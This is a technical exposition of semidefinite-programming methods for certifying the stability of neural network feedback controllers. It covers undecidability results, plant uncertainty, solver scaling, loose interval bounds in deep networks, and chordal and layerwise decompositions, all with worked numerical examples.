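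The search on sampled steps distinguishes a poor $V$ from a poor description of the network. It takes states from the tested region, computes the true loop's next state $x^+$ from each, and looks for a $P \succ 0$ with $V(x^+) < V(x)$ at every sample. Each sample gives one linear inequality in the entries of $P$, so a thousand samples of the pendulum give a thousand inequalities in three unknowns. If no $P$ satisfies them, no quadratic $V$ centred on the equilibrium can work on that region, however tight the sectors are. If some $P$ does, the sectors are more likely to be at fault, though a finite sample cannot prove it.

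### Why no program size is always enough

Enlarging a failing program with more constraints or polynomials of higher degree may help, but it cannot determine stability for every system. Korda proved that global asymptotic stability is undecidable for linear plants with ReLU networks, even if the plant's matrices and the network's weights and biases are all rational numbers.

The proof starts from a result that Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis published in 2001. They showed that the same question is undecidable for systems of the form $x^+ = \operatorname{sat}(Dx)$, where $D$ is a rational $n$-by-$n$ matrix and sat clips each entry to the interval $[-1, 1]$. Two ReLU neurons reproduce the clipping exactly:

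$$\operatorname{sat}(z) = \operatorname{ReLU}(z+1) - \operatorname{ReLU}(z-1) - 1.$$

At $z = 3$, for example, this gives $4 - 2 - 1 = 1$. Now set $A = 0$ and $B = I$, and let the network have one hidden layer of $2n$ neurons that computes

$$\pi(x) = \operatorname{ReLU}(Dx + \mathbf{1}) - \operatorname{ReLU}(Dx - \mathbf{1}) - \mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. The closed loop is then $x^+ = \operatorname{sat}(Dx)$. An algorithm that decided stability for all ReLU loops would also decide it for all saturated systems, which is impossible.

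It follows that nobody can compute, from the plant and the weights, a program size that is sufficient for every stable loop. If we could, we could also solve the program of that size exactly, which is slow but possible in principle. The program would have a solution if and only if the loop was stable, so we would have an algorithm for deciding stability, which cannot exist. Some stable loops may therefore need enormous programs, and for others every program may fail. This is a worst-case result, and Korda's program certified every stable loop in his random tests.

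Local stability is much easier to decide for the systems used in the proof. Near the origin no entry of $Dx$ reaches the clipping limit, so the loop is exactly $x^+ = Dx$ and the eigenvalues of $D$ determine whether it is stable. But no algorithm can decide in general whether the region of attraction contains a prescribed region such as the cube $[-1, 1]^n$. Every trajectory of $x^+ = \operatorname{sat}(Dx)$ is in this cube after one step, so the loop is globally stable exactly when the origin is locally stable and its region of attraction contains the cube.

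Exponential stability, which requires $\|x_k\| \le C\rho^k\|x_0\|$ for some constants $C > 0$ and $\rho < 1$, is also undecidable. If a saturated system is globally asymptotically stable, its trajectories go from the cube to the linear region within a bounded number of steps and then shrink geometrically, so the system is exponentially stable too.

Korda does prove a positive result under a related assumption. If a twice continuously differentiable function $W$ satisfies $W(x) \ge \|x\|^2$ and falls by at least $\|x\|^2$ at every step, then on any closed and bounded set some polynomial satisfies the same two inequalities. The theorem gives no bound on the polynomial's degree, and Korda could not show that exponential stability alone implies that such a $W$ exists.

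### What a valid certificate leaves out

A certificate that passes every check is a theorem about the matrices $A$ and $B$ and the network's weights. The machine can differ from them in several ways. Delay is a simple one to test on the one-neuron loop, which has an exact certificate for $|x| \le 3.89$. If the command takes effect two steps late, the loop becomes

$$x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k - 0.8\tanh(x_{k-2}).$$

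The linearisation has a pair of eigenvalues of magnitude 1.10, so the equilibrium is unstable. With a delay of one step, the largest magnitude is 0.89 and the equilibrium remains locally stable, but the old certificate does not prove this stability. The proof has to include the delay, for instance by storing past states as extra state variables.

When a network receives a state estimate from noisy sensors, it computes its command from the estimate rather than the true state, and the estimation error has its own dynamics. The stability certificate covers this error only if the semidefinite program includes it in the state.

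Discretising the plant changes its dynamics. In the Euler model of the pendulum, a rod that swings through the upright position with no torque keeps 73.3% of its angular velocity after 0.02 seconds. In the exact solution of the linear equation it keeps 76.9%, so the Euler model overstates the damping. Using the exact solution for the linear part removes this error, but not the error in the gravity term.

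### Certificates for an uncertain plant

Zhang and Xu handle errors in $A$ and $B$ by giving each entry a lower and an upper bound. They use a Schur complement to rewrite the main LMI so that it is linear in $A$ and $B$. If the rewritten LMI holds with the same $P$ and multipliers at every corner of the box of matrices defined by these bounds, it holds throughout the box. Because $P$ is shared, the proof also covers parameters that vary within their bounds from one step to the next.

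The number of corners can reach $2^{n(n+m)}$ for $n$ states and $m$ commands, which is 64 for the pendulum and about $8 \times 10^{28}$ for eight states and four commands. Zhang and Xu therefore derive a single LMI that bounds the effect of all the uncertain entries at once, using the matrix version of $2ab \le \gamma a^2 + b^2/\gamma$. They compare the two methods on a chain of carts joined by springs and dampers, with stiffness and damping each uncertain by 5%.

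| Carts | Time, all corners | Time, single bound | Volume, all corners | Volume, single bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.103 s | 0.098 s | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 2.153 s | 0.142 s | 288.9 | 288.2 |
| 3 | 673.4 s | 0.169 s | 2051 | 2036 |
| 4 | Over 3 hours | 0.320 s | None | 22,473 |

With three carts, the single bound is about 4,000 times faster and reduces the certified volume by less than 1%. Zhang and Xu also tested the pendulum controller of Yin and colleagues with a rod between 0.49 and 0.51 m long. The single bound certified an area of 1.560, compared with 1.561 using all corners, and the area shrank as they widened the interval.

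The pendulum result is for a linear plant, so the proof does not cover the sine in the gravity term. The friction is a tenth of that in the original model, so the areas in the two studies are not comparable. The method adds some conservatism by letting the entries vary independently, although a change in rod length moves three of them together. It also requires $\pi(0) = 0$, which keeps the equilibrium at the origin for every plant in the box.

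Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Free Verification for Neural Network Controlled Systems*, put measurements of the plant into the SDP in place of a model. Let the columns of $U_0$ and $X_0$ be recorded commands and states, and those of $X_1$ the states one step later. For a linear plant,

$$\begin{bmatrix} B & A \end{bmatrix} = X_1 \begin{bmatrix} U_0 \\ X_0 \end{bmatrix}^\dagger,$$

where $\dagger$ denotes a right inverse. It exists only if the stacked matrix has rank $n + m$. Their vehicle has four states and one command, so it needs at least five measurements. With fewer, the program is infeasible whatever the controller does, which is one more cause of infeasibility that has nothing to do with stability. From five measurements on, the solution is almost the same as with a known model.

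The paper's program proves less about the region of attraction than the plots suggest. It has no counterpart of the small LMIs, and its conditions still hold if we multiply all the unknowns by the same positive number, so they prove stability near the equilibrium but do not fix the size of the ellipsoid. The pendulum example is also a weak test because, with the signs in the paper's equation, the chosen equilibrium is the hanging position, which is stable without any controller.

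The larger restriction is that the measurements must be noise-free. In the pendulum example, the initial states lie within about 0.01 of the equilibrium, so a sensor error of 0.001 could be a tenth of the signal, and the program would then certify a plant that differs from the real one. Wang, Xiong and colleagues leave noisy data to future work. If an engineer can bound the noise well enough to bound each entry of $A$ and $B$, the interval method already applies.

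## Why the program becomes expensive as the network grows

When the network is large, the solver can run out of time or memory, or the bounds on the neurons can become so loose that no certificate exists. *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming* (Majumdar, Hall and Ahmadi, 2019) describes scalability as historically a major obstacle to using semidefinite programming in control. For neural network controllers, the network size at which scalability becomes an obstacle depends heavily on which constraints describe the activations.

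### What the solver does in one iteration

MOSEK, SeDuMi and most other general SDP solvers use interior-point methods. Write the LMI as

$$Z(y) = F_0 + y_1F_1 + \dots + y_mF_m \succ 0,$$

where $y$ lists the $m$ unknowns (the entries of $P$ and the multipliers) and $Z$ has $n$ rows. In the stability program $Z = -M$. The simplest interior-point method starts from a $y$ that satisfies the LMI and minimises

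$$t\,c^\top y - \log\det Z(y)$$

for larger and larger values of $t$, where $c^\top y$ is the objective. The logarithmic term grows without limit as $Z$ approaches a singular matrix, so it keeps $y$ inside the feasible set. A larger $t$ gives the objective more weight and lets $y$ move closer to the boundary.

The linear example in the first section shows this with one unknown. It minimises $p$ subject to a 2-by-2 LMI whose determinant is $0.5625p - 1$. The function $tp - \log(0.5625p - 1)$ has its minimum at $p = 16/9 + 1/t$, which is 2.778 for $t = 1$ and 1.788 for $t = 100$. As $t$ grows, this point approaches the optimum, $16/9$, from inside the feasible set.

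With many unknowns there is no such formula, so the solver takes Newton steps. Each step solves $m$ linear equations, $H\,\Delta y = -g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the function above and

$$H_{ij} = \operatorname{trace}\left(Z^{-1}F_iZ^{-1}F_j\right).$$

MOSEK and SeDuMi use primal-dual versions, which also update a second matrix, but the linear system they solve has the same size and a similar form.

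Most of the computation goes into forming and solving this system. To form $H$, the solver can compute $Z^{-1}F_iZ^{-1}$ for each $i$, which takes about $n^3$ operations each time, or $mn^3$ in total. It then multiplies each result entrywise with every $F_j$ and adds up the products, which takes $n^2$ operations for each of $m^2$ pairs. Forming the system therefore takes about $mn^3 + m^2n^2$ operations. Solving it by Cholesky factorisation takes about $m^3$ more, and storing it takes memory for $m^2$ numbers.

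*RepLAB* (2019) gives the same figures for solving and storing the system, and says that the factorisation dominates when $m$ is much larger than $n$. This is true when the structure of the matrices $F_i$ makes $H$ quick to form. By the general count, forming $H$ takes more operations than factoring it until $m$ exceeds $n^2$. The number of iterations grows much more slowly than the work in each one. *Complexity of Chordal Conversion for Sparse Semidefinite Programs with Small Treewidth* (2023) gives a bound on the number of iterations proportional to $\sqrt{n}\log(1/\epsilon)$ for accuracy $\epsilon$.

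The matrices $F_i$ can also take up a lot of memory, up to $mn^2$ numbers if they are dense. According to *A Faster Interior Point Method for Semidefinite Programming* (2020), reading them is in most cases the slowest part of each iteration of its algorithm.

### How low-rank constraints reduce the work

A sector constraint is a product of two linear functions of the stacked vector $z = (x, w)$. If we write these functions as $a_j^\top z$ and $b_j^\top z$, the coefficient matrix of the multiplier $\lambda_j$ is, up to sign, $\tfrac12(a_jb_j^\top + b_ja_j^\top)$, which has rank at most two. The entry of $H$ for two multipliers then simplifies to

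$$H_{jk} = \tfrac12\left[(a_j^\top Z^{-1}a_k)(b_j^\top Z^{-1}b_k) + (a_j^\top Z^{-1}b_k)(b_j^\top Z^{-1}a_k)\right].$$

The solver now computes only matrix-vector products and inner products, so the number of operations needed to form $H$ falls from $mn^3 + m^2n^2$ to about $mn^2 + m^2n$. Pairwise slope constraints have the same product form. The coefficient matrices of the entries of $P$ have rank at most four, so they allow a similar reduction.

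For 1,000 neurons with sector constraints only, this reduces the work per iteration from about $2 \times 10^{12}$ operations to $3 \times 10^9$, ignoring constant factors. It also saves memory. Storing the coefficient matrices in full would take about 8 GB, but the vectors $a_j$ and $b_j$ need only 16 MB.

The solver has to be able to use this low-rank structure. *A bounded degree SOS hierarchy for polynomial optimization* (2015) uses the solver SDPT3, which exploits rank-one constraint matrices to save memory and time. *Solving clustered low-rank semidefinite programs arising from polynomial optimization* (2022) extends the idea to more general low-rank matrices. Both approaches still need $m^3$ operations to solve the system and $m^2$ numbers to store it, so low rank helps little when $m$ is very large.

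How a modelling package passes the problem to the solver can matter as much. If the package introduces a matrix of unknowns and sets each entry equal to the corresponding entry of $-M$, the linear system has $n(n+1)/2$ rows. For 1,000 neurons with sector constraints, that is 502,503 rows instead of 1,003. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in experiments on a related program, solving the dual problem was almost always much faster than solving the primal, which is consistent with this count.

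### Counting the unknowns

The table below applies these formulas to a plant with two states, so its figures are calculated rather than measured. They cover only the main LMI, use eight bytes per number, and exclude any savings from low rank or sparsity.

| Constraints on the activations | Neurons | Matrix size $n$ | Unknowns $m$ | Memory for $H$ | Operations per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
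| Sectors only | 64 | 66 | 67 | 36 kB | $4 \times 10^7$ |
| Sectors only | 256 | 258 | 259 | 0.5 MB | $9 \times 10^9$ |
| Sectors only | 1,000 | 1,002 | 1,003 | 8 MB | $2 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Sectors and all pairs | 64 | 66 | 2,083 | 35 MB | $3 \times 10^{10}$ |
| Sectors and all pairs | 256 | 258 | 32,899 | 8.7 GB | $1 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Sectors and all pairs | 1,000 | 1,002 | 500,503 | 2 TB | $4 \times 10^{17}$ |
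| Sectors and off-by-one | 64 | 130 | 2,339 | 44 MB | $1 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Sectors and off-by-one | 256 | 514 | 33,923 | 9.2 GB | $3 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Sectors and off-by-one | 1,000 | 2,002 | 504,503 | 2 TB | $1 \times 10^{18}$ |

With only sector constraints, the unknowns are the three entries of $P$ and one multiplier per neuron. Including a multiplier for every pair of the $N$ neurons adds $N(N-1)/2$ unknowns. A program for 1,000 neurons with only sector constraints has fewer unknowns than one for 64 neurons that also has a multiplier for every pair, so the number of neurons alone is a poor guide to how much computation the program needs.

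At 100 billion operations per second, an iteration for 1,000 neurons takes about 20 seconds with sector constraints and over 40 days with constraints on all pairs of neurons. Exploiting low rank would only shorten the 40 days to about two weeks, because the factorisation would still take $m^3$ operations. Newton and Papachristodoulou warn that slope constraints scale badly because their number grows with the number of pairs.

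Off-by-one constraints take about as much computation as pairwise ones. They add only one multiplier per neuron, but they also enlarge $P$, as described earlier. With 64 neurons, $P$ has 2,211 distinct entries instead of three, and the main LMI has 66 rows for the extended state and 64 for the activation outputs. The small LMIs that keep the ellipsoid inside the boxes also grow, from 3-by-3 to 67-by-67, because they contain $P$.

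Yin and colleagues note that the larger $P$ makes the computation take longer. An engineer can limit the growth by applying the off-by-one constraint to only some of the neurons. If it is applied to 10 of the 64 neurons, $P$ is a 12-by-12 matrix, the main LMI has 76 rows, and the program has 152 unknowns.

A large plant can increase the computation required even when the network is small. With 50 state variables, $P$ has 1,275 distinct entries before the program includes any neurons.

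### Measured run times

The most detailed timings are for LipSDP, the program that bounds a network's Lipschitz constant. Its main LMI uses the same activation constraints and has nearly the same size as the stability LMI, but it has a single unknown in place of $P$. Fazlyab and colleagues solved it in 2019 with MATLAB, CVX and MOSEK on a 9-core processor with 16 GB of memory. For networks with one hidden layer, they report these times in seconds:

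| Hidden neurons | One multiplier per neuron | One multiplier for the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.22 | 2.85 |
| 1,000 | 27.91 | 17.88 |
| 2,000 | 200.88 | 146.09 |
| 2,500 | 376.07 | 245.94 |
| 3,000 | 734.63 | 473.25 |

With one multiplier per neuron, the solving time rises by a factor of 141 between 500 and 3,000 neurons, growing roughly as the network's size to the power 2.8. Under the general count, the time would grow as the fourth power, so the solver probably exploits some of the structure described above. But the growth is steeper at the end of this range, where going from 2,500 to 3,000 neurons, a 20% increase, nearly doubles the time.

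The last column shows how much of the running time comes from the size of the matrix. With one multiplier for the whole layer, the program has only two unknowns, however many neurons there are. At 3,000 neurons, it still takes almost two thirds as long as the program with 3,001 unknowns. Once there is only one multiplier per neuron, using fewer cannot reduce the running time much further, because the solver still has to factor and multiply matrices with about 3,000 rows.

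The stability program with sectors only should take a similar time for a network with one hidden layer of the same size. It has two more unknowns for a two-state plant, and its additional LMIs are only 3-by-3. A grid search over 20 input bounds for the largest certified region would then take about four hours for 3,000 neurons on that machine.

Fazlyab and colleagues also tested pairwise multipliers on a layer of 100 neurons. The computation time grew quadratically with the number of neurons they coupled, and they concluded that the method is intractable even for modestly large networks. These multipliers do not give valid Lipschitz bounds, as explained earlier, but that does not affect the timings. By the count above, the matrix $H$ alone would fill 16 GB of memory at about 300 neurons.

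The largest network in the paper had 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons each, or 50,000 neurons in all. Bounding its Lipschitz constant took about 12 minutes. The method split the network into pieces of five layers, bounded the Lipschitz constant of each piece, and multiplied the bounds, instead of solving one program for the whole network.

A stability proof cannot simply use the resulting product. For an equilibrium at the origin, a Lipschitz bound $L$ gives $\|u\| \le L\|x\|$. Because $u = 0$ also satisfies this inequality, a proof that relies on the bound alone cannot succeed if the plant is unstable without control. Engineers can subtract a linear controller from the network and bound only the remainder, but the bound still does not restrict the direction of the remaining command.

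Xue and colleagues tested deeper networks without splitting them. They ran LipSDP and their own version of it, which replaces the large LMI with several smaller ones without losing accuracy. The tests covered 50 random networks with widths from 10 to 50 and depths from 5 to 50, the largest of which had 2,450 hidden neurons. They used MOSEK 9.3 on an Intel i9-9940X machine with 125 GB of memory.

Their version was much faster for networks deeper than about 20 layers, but not necessarily for those with 10 or fewer. It also used more resources, and on the largest network the machine sometimes terminated the process when they coupled each neuron to eight or more of its neighbours.

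Width remains the harder problem. Each of the smaller LMIs covers neighbouring layers, so it is still large if those layers are wide. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) makes this point about earlier speed-ups and states that no acceleration method was known to work for networks that are both deep and wide. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, process a network layer by layer, which again takes advantage of depth. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes severe scalability problems for the deep and wide networks used in practice.

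Papers report memory use less often. *Modified Interior-Point Method for Large-and-Sparse Low-Rank Semidefinite Programs* (2017) reports it for a different problem, filling in the missing entries of a matrix. The standard version of SeDuMi ran out of memory at about $n = 800$ on a workstation with 16 GB. Storing $H$ for the paper's largest problem, which has 631,000 unknowns, would have taken 1,600 GB. That figure corresponds to storing only half of the symmetric matrix. Doing the same would halve the memory figures in the table of unknowns.

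Yin and colleagues' stability examples have 64 neurons each and are much smaller than these Lipschitz programs. If the off-by-one constraints in the vehicle example cover every neuron, that program has at least 2,474 unknowns, more than a sector-only program would have for the same plant and 2,000 neurons. These examples may not be the largest networks that anyone has certified, and the computation needed for the sector-only program is no reason to stop at 64 neurons.

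*Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* reports a more recent timing of 1.03 seconds for the method of Yin and colleagues on a plant with two states. The timing is for a single network, so it does not show how running time grows with network size.

### When the bounds fail before the solver does

A small program can also be infeasible because the error in interval bound propagation grows with depth. This error widens the sectors until they include a controller that does not stabilise the plant.

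An invented example makes this exact. Take the plant $x^+ = 1.2x + u$ again, and a tanh network with $L$ hidden layers of four neurons and no biases. All four first-layer inputs equal $x$, and the weight matrix between any two hidden layers is

$$W = \frac12\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The output is $u = -0.2(w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + w_4)$ if $L$ is odd and $u = -0.4w_1$ if $L$ is even, where the $w_i$ are the outputs of the last hidden layer. For every $L$, the network then behaves like $u = -0.8x$ near the origin. With $L = 1$, the network is the controller $u = -0.8\tanh(x)$ from the earlier one-neuron loop.

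Multiplying four equal values $s$ by $W$ gives $(2s, 0, 0, 0)$, and multiplying $(s, 0, 0, 0)$ by $W$ gives four copies of $s/2$, so the true signal alternates between one neuron and all four. Interval bound propagation does not capture this pattern. The absolute weights in each row add up to 2, so the interval radius follows $r_{k+1} = 2\tanh(r_k)$ for every neuron, including those whose input is always zero.

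For $|x| \le 0.5$, the bounds are as follows.

| Hidden layer | Largest true input | Interval bound | Lower sector slope $\alpha_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.924 |
| 2 | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.788 |
| 3 | 0.364 | 1.456 | 0.616 |
| 4 | 0.697 | 1.794 | 0.527 |
| 5 | 0.301 | 1.892 | 0.505 |

By the fifth layer, the interval is more than six times as wide as the true range. To see what this does to the proof, replace every neuron in layer $k$ by a linear one, $w = \alpha_k v$. These linear neurons satisfy all the sector constraints, so a solution of the main LMI would prove that the loop containing them is stable too. Their controller is $u = -Kx$ with

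$$K = 0.8\,\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_L = \frac{0.8\tanh(r_L)}{2^{L-1}\,r_1}.$$

The plant needs a gain above 0.2 for the loop to converge. With $r_1 = 0.5$, the formula gives gains of 0.739, 0.582, 0.359, 0.189 and 0.096 for one to five layers. At four layers, the linear loop with gain 0.189 is $x^+ = 1.011x$, which diverges, so the main LMI has no solution, even though it has only 17 unknowns and a 17-by-17 matrix. The actual four-layer network has a gain of at least 0.48 throughout the same range, so its loop converges.

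With three layers, the program still certifies the whole interval $|x| \le 0.5$, since $P = 4$ and multipliers of 20, 7 and 4 for the neurons in the first, second and third layers satisfy the main LMI.

Shrinking the interval makes a proof possible again for deeper networks, but the certified region shrinks too. For an interval $|x| \le \delta$, the formula for $K$ gives less than $0.8/(2^{L-1}\delta)$. Since $K$ must exceed 0.2, $\delta$ must be below $4/2^{L-1}$, so this limit halves with every added layer. The exact limits are slightly lower:

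| Hidden layers | True region of attraction | No sector certificate beyond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\lvert x\rvert < 3.997$ | 3.997 |
| 2 | $\lvert x\rvert < 1.915$ | 1.915 |
| 3 | $\lvert x\rvert < 1.777$ | 0.947 |
| 4 | $\lvert x\rvert < 1.413$ | 0.472 |
| 5 | $\lvert x\rvert < 1.355$ | 0.236 |

From three layers on, the true region shrinks slowly, while the limit on how much of it a certificate can cover keeps halving. At five layers, a certificate can cover at most about a sixth of the true region.

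Trained weights are less regular than these, so the example shows that depth can cause infeasibility but doesn't show how early this happens in practice. Wider layers can make the effect stronger. With $h$ neurons per layer and weights of $\pm 1/\sqrt{h}$, the interval radius grows by a factor of up to $\sqrt{h}$ per layer until tanh saturates, and the lower sector slope tends to $1/\sqrt{h}$. This limit is 0.5 for four neurons and 0.125 for 64, so the sector gets closer to the global sector, $[0, 1]$, as layers widen, but doesn't reach it.

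A better way of propagating the bounds can avoid much of this loss. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* computes a sector for a whole trained network. The network controls a plant that is stable as long as the controller's slope lies between $-3$ and $-1.276$. The computed sector reaches the critical slope of $-1.276$ when the input range extends to 12.2, which is also where the network's own graph reaches it. However, the method applies only to a special class of plants and to networks without biases.

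The linear substitution also gives a quick test to run before starting a large SDP. Put the lower sector slopes of each layer in a diagonal matrix $D^k$ and compute the eigenvalues of

$$A + BW^{L+1}D^LW^L\cdots D^1W^1.$$

If an eigenvalue has magnitude 1 or more, the sector-only program is infeasible, so there is no need to solve it. Testing other gains, chosen at random from within the sectors, may reveal infeasibility that this choice does not. Passing the test does not guarantee that a certificate exists.

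Pairwise slope constraints can exclude some of the false controllers that loose sectors admit. In the four-layer example at $x = 0.5$, the linear neurons in the first layer have input 0.500 and output 0.462, and those in the third have input 0.364 and output 0.224. The outputs differ by more than the inputs, which is impossible for two points on the graph of tanh. A pairwise constraint rules out this combination and may make the program feasible again. Pairwise constraints add up to 120 multipliers with 16 neurons and up to 32,640 with 256.

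## Reducing the cost of the semidefinite program

The simplest way to shrink the program is to remove multipliers, and the most drastic is to train a different controller. Much of the evidence for the methods in between comes from studies of isolated networks, which examine how far the output can move rather than whether a closed loop converges. We therefore also need to consider what changes for each of these methods when the plant feeds the network's output back to its input.

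### Removing multipliers

It makes sense to drop the multipliers for pairs of neurons first, because they make up most of the unknowns. For the pendulum controller, dropping them all leaves 67 unknowns instead of 2,083. A compromise is to keep only pairs within the same layer. The two layers of 32 neurons contain 992 such pairs in total, so the program has 1,059 unknowns and the linear system's matrix $H$ takes 9 MB instead of 35 MB. With $L$ layers of equal width, about one pair in $L$ lies within a layer, so the memory falls by a factor of roughly $L^2$.

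A tanh network with trained biases usually loses nothing, because nearly all its pairwise multipliers must be zero anyway, but the loss can matter in a network without biases. In the earlier example with four hidden layers, sector constraints alone admit a false controller in which every neuron in layer $k$ multiplies its input by $\alpha_k$. Only pairs from different layers can exclude this controller, because the outputs of two neurons in the same layer differ by exactly $\alpha_k$ times the difference in their inputs, which is an allowed slope between 0 and 1.

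Going further, to one multiplier per layer, saves little more, as the Lipschitz timings showed.

### Splitting the matrix along the layers

A sector constraint for layer $k$ involves only the outputs of layers $k-1$ and $k$, so most blocks of the main LMI are zero in a deep network. To use this sparsity, we can represent it as a graph with one vertex for each layer and an edge between two vertices if the matrix can have a nonzero block for that pair. For an isolated network the graph is a chain, as *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (2021) illustrates.

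A clique is a set of vertices that are all connected to each other. A graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more vertices has a chord, an edge between two vertices that are not neighbours in the cycle. If a matrix has a chordal pattern, it is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, each of which is nonzero only on one clique. Several small conditions can therefore replace one large condition without loss.

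In a closed loop, the change in $V$ depends on $x$ and, through the command, on the last layer. This adds an edge between the two that closes the chain into a ring. With three hidden layers, the ring runs from $x$ through $w^1$, $w^2$ and $w^3$ back to $x$, and it has no chord. Adding a chord between $x$ and $w^2$ gives the cliques $\{x, w^1, w^2\}$ and $\{x, w^2, w^3\}$.

For a numerical example, take the plant $x^+ = 1.2x + u$ and a network with one neuron per layer:

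$$w^1 = \tanh(x), \quad w^2 = \tanh(w^1), \quad w^3 = \tanh(w^2), \quad u = -0.8w^3.$$

For $|x| \le 0.5$, every neuron satisfies the sector $[0.9, 1]$. With $P = 1$ and all three multipliers equal to 10, the main LMI requires the following matrix to be positive definite:

$$-M = \begin{bmatrix} 8.56 & -9.5 & 0 & 0.96 \\ -9.5 & 19 & -9.5 & 0 \\ 0 & -9.5 & 19 & -9.5 \\ 0.96 & 0 & -9.5 & 9.36 \end{bmatrix}.$$

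It splits into one matrix for $(x, w^1, w^2)$ and one for $(x, w^2, w^3)$:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 6.5 & -9.5 & 3 \\ -9.5 & 19 & -9.5 \\ 3 & -9.5 & 7 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \begin{bmatrix} 2.06 & -3 & 0.96 \\ -3 & 12 & -9.5 \\ 0.96 & -9.5 & 9.36 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Both are positive definite, and adding them in the matching rows and columns gives $-M$. (Multiplying $P$ and the multipliers by 4 certifies the whole interval $|x| \le 0.5$.) The entry for $x$ and $w^2$ is zero in $-M$, but the chord allows it to be $3$ in one part and $-3$ in the other, which cancel. If both had to be zero, no split into positive definite parts would exist.

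Feedback through the plant therefore only adds $x$ to every clique, so the sparsity pattern remains useful if the state has few dimensions. Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, prove the corresponding result for safety conditions on an isolated network. These conditions may contain any quadratic relation between the network's input and output, and the change in $V$ has this form. They tested networks that had learned the motion of a cart and pole, not controllers in a loop, and report large speed-ups with no loss of accuracy. Splitting the smaller matrices a second time gave another significant gain.

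Splitting the matrix saves more computation in deeper networks. For two states and 20 layers of 50 neurons, one 1,002-by-1,002 matrix becomes 19 matrices of size 102. Factoring all 19 takes about a fiftieth of the operations needed to factor the original. But the solver must also compute how to divide the entries that neighbouring cliques share, which adds 24,804 unknowns to the original 1,003. This extra work helps explain why the Lipschitz version of the method was not necessarily faster for networks with ten or fewer layers. The solver COSMO can merge cliques to limit the overlap, as *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes.

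Splitting the matrix into cliques doesn't help with the pendulum controller, because with two hidden layers the ring is a triangle and the only clique is the whole matrix. Constraints on pairs of neurons in the same layer preserve the sparsity pattern, but constraints on pairs from distant layers add edges. Off-by-one constraints on every neuron fill the whole matrix, because $V$ then depends on a stored value for each neuron.

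### Working through the layers one at a time

For a Lipschitz bound, the chain structure allows an even smaller calculation. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, start from LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron and eliminate the layers in order. Let $W_i$ be the weight matrix of layer $i$ and $\Lambda_i$ the diagonal matrix of its multipliers. Starting from $M_0 = I$, they compute

$$M_i = \Lambda_i - \tfrac14 \Lambda_i W_i M_{i-1}^{-1} W_i^\top \Lambda_i$$

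for each hidden layer. If every $M_i$ is positive definite, the Lipschitz bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $W_\ell M_{\ell-1}^{-1} W_\ell^\top$, where $W_\ell$ belongs to the output layer.

The elimination is exact for given multipliers, but the method is approximate because it chooses the multipliers one layer at a time, without considering weights beyond the next layer. The more accurate version solves a small SDP for each layer. The faster version needs no SDP and sets all multipliers in layer $i$ to $2/\sigma_i$, where $\sigma_i$ is the largest eigenvalue of $W_i M_{i-1}^{-1} W_i^\top$.

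For example, a network whose two neurons receive $2x_1$ and $x_2$, and whose output is the second neuron alone, has a true Lipschitz constant of 1. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives a bound of 2, the fast version gives 1.51, and the version with a small SDP gives 1. The fast version is never worse than the product of the norms, because the smallest eigenvalue of $M_i$ is $1/\sigma_i$.

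Xu and Sivaranjani report speed-ups of up to several thousand times for deep networks, with bounds better than or very close to those of existing methods. These results are for networks in isolation.

The elimination also works for the stability LMI if we keep $x$ until the end. We can then check a given $P$ and given multipliers layer by layer. Choosing the multipliers layer by layer is harder, because their effect on stability depends on $P$ and on the command the last layer produces.

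### Certifying the network first

Another option is to summarise the whole network with one quadratic constraint and then forget its neurons. With the equilibrium at the origin, the first stage finds a symmetric matrix $Q$ such that

$$\begin{bmatrix} x \\ u \end{bmatrix}^\top Q \begin{bmatrix} x \\ u \end{bmatrix} \ge 0 \quad \text{whenever } u = \pi(x)$$

in the tested region. The second stage looks for $P \succ 0$ and a single multiplier $\tau \ge 0$ with

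$$\begin{bmatrix} A^\top P A - P & A^\top P B \\ B^\top P A & B^\top P B \end{bmatrix} + \tau Q \prec 0.$$

For the pendulum's linear model, this is a 3-by-3 matrix with four unknowns, however many neurons the network has.

Suppose the first stage proves that $-u$ always lies between $0.5x$ and $0.8x$. This gives the constraint $(-u - 0.5x)(0.8x + u) \ge 0$. With $P = 1$, the second-stage matrices for the plants $x^+ = 1.2x + u$ and $x^+ = 1.4x + u$ are

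$$\begin{bmatrix} -0.36 & -0.1 \\ -0.1 & -1 \end{bmatrix} \ (\tau = 2) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{bmatrix} -0.24 & -0.55 \\ -0.55 & -2 \end{bmatrix} \ (\tau = 3).$$

Both matrices are negative definite, so one analysis of the network covers both plants. This saves the most computation when an engineer tries many plant designs with the same controller. For a single plant it may save none, because finding $Q$ with an LMI over all the neurons requires a matrix as large as the original.

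The drawback is that the first stage has to choose $Q$ without information about which directions matter for the plant. For example, a Lipschitz bound is a valid $Q$, but it is useless for an unstable plant. Hashemi and colleagues avoid this problem by making $Q$ depend on the unknown $P$ and solving for everything together, so they can no longer solve the problem in separate stages.

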